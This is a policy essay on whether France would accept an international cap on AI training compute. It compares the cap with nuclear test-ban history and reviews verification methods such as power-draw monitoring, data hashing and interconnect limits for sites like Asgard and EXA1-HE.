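France has accepted a limit on its most important weapons before. In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing and announced a final series of tests. France carried out six in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It ratified the treaty in April 1998 and dismantled the test site. The treaty does not exempt the armed forces, though it lets a state withdraw to protect its supreme interests.

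France could stop nuclear testing because it had a substitute. The last tests helped to validate a warhead design that would not need further explosions, and they provided data for checking computer models. French scientists have since relied on simulation, using supercomputers, X-ray machines and a giant laser near Bordeaux. France gave up testing but kept its weapons and the means to maintain them. The closest equivalent for AI is a ban on large training runs under which the armed forces still have good models on their own machines.

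The nuclear test ban is an imperfect precedent for limits on AI. A model that defends a network may have to beat an attacker's newer model, while a warhead only has to keep working. When France accepted the test ban, it had carried out about 200 tests and had the weapons it wanted, but it is still behind in frontier AI. Seismometers abroad can detect a nuclear test, but nobody outside France can detect a training run at Mont-Valérien. France could also accept the test ban because it remained free to build as many supercomputers as it liked, and a compute cap would restrict those machines.

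France's response to the 1963 test ban may be a better guide. That year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France had exploded its first atomic bomb only three years before and did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. It refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. France's position in frontier AI today is closer to its nuclear position in 1963 than in 1996. It might be readier to sign a cap after Mistral or another European laboratory has trained a model near the frontier.

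### Checking a classified site

Inspectors at Asgard would need to know whether anyone had trained more than the treaty allows, without learning what French intelligence officers read. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. To tell them apart, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from closed missile canisters. The paper notes that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm. But a compute cap does not need such a test, because it limits the amount of training, and training leaves physical traces.

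Inspectors may find it easier to enter a military site than to see what they need once inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, under a procedure called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, according to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The host may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. But if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

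Inspectors at Mont-Valérien could count the chips in a random selection of cabinets while the screens were blank. They would learn much less about past training, because an operator can delete a model completely, whereas chemical weapons leave residues. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before giving them access. In that time, Asgard could finish a training run of almost 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or its operator could erase one. Scher and colleagues would shorten the wait to 24 hours, but a site like this would still need continuous monitoring.

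One way to check what a chip is being used for is to measure the electricity it draws. When a chip trains a model, it processes a batch of data, then updates the parameters. The update draws less power, so training produces a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not been shown. They also tried to disguise training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise, which mixed light fine-tuning with decoy inference, often evaded detection until they added a rule to detect the drop in power during updates.

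Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, using a reference recording of only the permitted work, inference and idling, and having the software flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recording, typically within three seconds. But the method failed without warning if the operator secretly trained a model while the reference was being recorded. In one test, 18 contaminated samples out of about 360 were enough to hide later training completely.

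This weakness is serious for a treaty that permits military fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so even an honestly made reference recording at Asgard would contain the pattern that the software is supposed to flag. Inspectors would have to measure how long training lasts instead of whether it happens. Asgard could reach the limit for existing models in about a day, so training that continued for several days would need an explanation. However, AMIAD might be fine-tuning several models in turn.

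France would have good reason to object to a fast probe on each chip, because a device meant to count training runs could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover models' parameters and even users' text.

A slow meter on the building's main power supply would reveal much less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a meter that takes as few as two readings a second. Its readings could be used to detect the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but would need roughly two to four times as much computing to train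 an equally good model. Even against the best disguise, a day of monitoring caught 87% of runs. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre.

Even the slow meter would show when French analysts were unusually busy, for example before a military operation. The two sides could instead agree on a device that sends only an alarm. France would have to be sure that the device sends nothing else, and the inspectors would have to be sure that France has not tampered with it.

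*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to handle that distrust in a different device, which monitors the data entering and leaving a cluster. The device gives inspectors only hashes, short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. An optical splitter lets the operator see everything the inspectors receive. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

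Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for companies that serve customers over the internet, and they have not built it. Asgard has no internet connection, so the device would have to sit between the machine and the ministry's other secret systems. France would surely want any facility that handles the data to be in France and under French guard.

Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference does. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body limit the speed of those links. If engineers divided Asgard into groups of 64 chips with only slow connections between the groups, each group could fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens in under three days, but would need 15 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any data.

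This is probably the best fit for AMIAD's work, though it may not last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters. Security features built into chips might eventually help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges them better suited to checking single chips than whole training runs.

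None of these methods would find a second, undeclared Asgard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that small hidden sites are the weak point. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, but a machine with 3,000 chips needs only about 4 megawatts. Sales records are more promising, especially for France, which has to buy its AI chips abroad, so foreign suppliers could help confirm its declaration. This would be harder for China, which makes some of its own chips.

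### Computers that simulate weapons

France would probably guard EXA1-HE even more closely than Asgard, and the machine is also harder to check. Physics programs often calculate a small step forward in time, exchange results between chips and repeat. Kimpson and colleagues warn that non-AI work with a regular cycle can set off their detector. A weapons simulation might therefore cause false alarms, and inspectors could dismiss a real training run as another one.

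Inspectors could reduce the false alarms by recording the weapons programs in advance, but France would be very unlikely to allow that. It would have a military reason to refuse and also a legal one, because the NPT forbids it to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Asking for a plausible account of the work would not help much either, because running simulations is normal for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The question would be more useful with an AI company, which the RAND paper says might look suspicious if it claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

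*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends keeping AI data centres away from other computing and from sensitive military sites. The French weapons division, however, plans to use EXA1-HE for both simulation and AI.

Weapons simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI does, and Scher and colleagues would allow limits on precision. If EXA1-HE could use only 64-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than seven months instead of about 15 days. Someone would first have to design a lock to enforce this limit that the French could examine but not remove. The limit might also suit future machines less well, because newer AI chips offer relatively less 64-bit performance and physicists are learning to use lower precision.

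The other nuclear powers share France's interest in keeping inspectors out, so an exemption for weapons simulation may be easier to obtain than one for military AI. It would also be easy to abuse. France's EXA1-HE would need more than four years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but El Capitan, an American weapons-simulation machine with about 44,500 accelerators, could do it in roughly two months. France should be wary of a clause that protects its own laboratory but also leaves America's free to train frontier models.

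### What France might take instead

Other governments could offer France something in return for giving up a military exemption, most obviously access to allied models. Without that access, a cap below the level of today's best models would leave French cyber defence permanently behind. France's decision would probably depend on whether it could use the models without another state's permission.

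Access over the internet would fail that test, because Washington could end it in an afternoon, as it did in June 2026. Washington could promise in a treaty not to cut off access, but French officials would still have to send military code to an American server to have it checked for flaws.

A copy of the model on French machines would be much better. AMIAD could run it on an isolated network and, if the agreement allowed, fine-tune it. France still could not build such a model, but a cap would prohibit anyone else from building a better one, so the copy would keep its value for longer than it would today, when a new model may be outdated within months. France would want to have the copy before signing.

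The American developer would be giving away its most valuable product, and the US government would worry about leaks. Mistral would also have reason to object, because the ministry would need Mistral less.

History suggests that France cares a great deal about keeping control. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that American help might make French atmospheric nuclear tests unnecessary, and de Gaulle declined. In the 1990s French and American weapons laboratories cooperated on the lasers that both countries planned to use for simulation, but France built and runs its own. A model that AMIAD can keep and alter would be more like the laser project than Kennedy's offer, because France would control the model.

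Access to chips would be another useful inducement. Scher and colleagues present it as a reason to join the treaty, with sales between parties normally approved. France cannot make advanced chips, so a guaranteed supply might be worth more to it than a military exemption that it lacked the hardware to use. But the treaty's technical body would still have to approve each delivery, so France would depend on others whenever it replaced Asgard.

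A permanent seat on the treaty's governing council would give France some protection against that. With a veto, it could block changes to the cap and have a say in inspections. French inspectors could also visit American and Chinese sites, which would make foreign visits to Mont-Valérien easier to defend in the National Assembly. Washington and Beijing might resist, because every additional veto makes the treaty harder to adjust when the technology changes.
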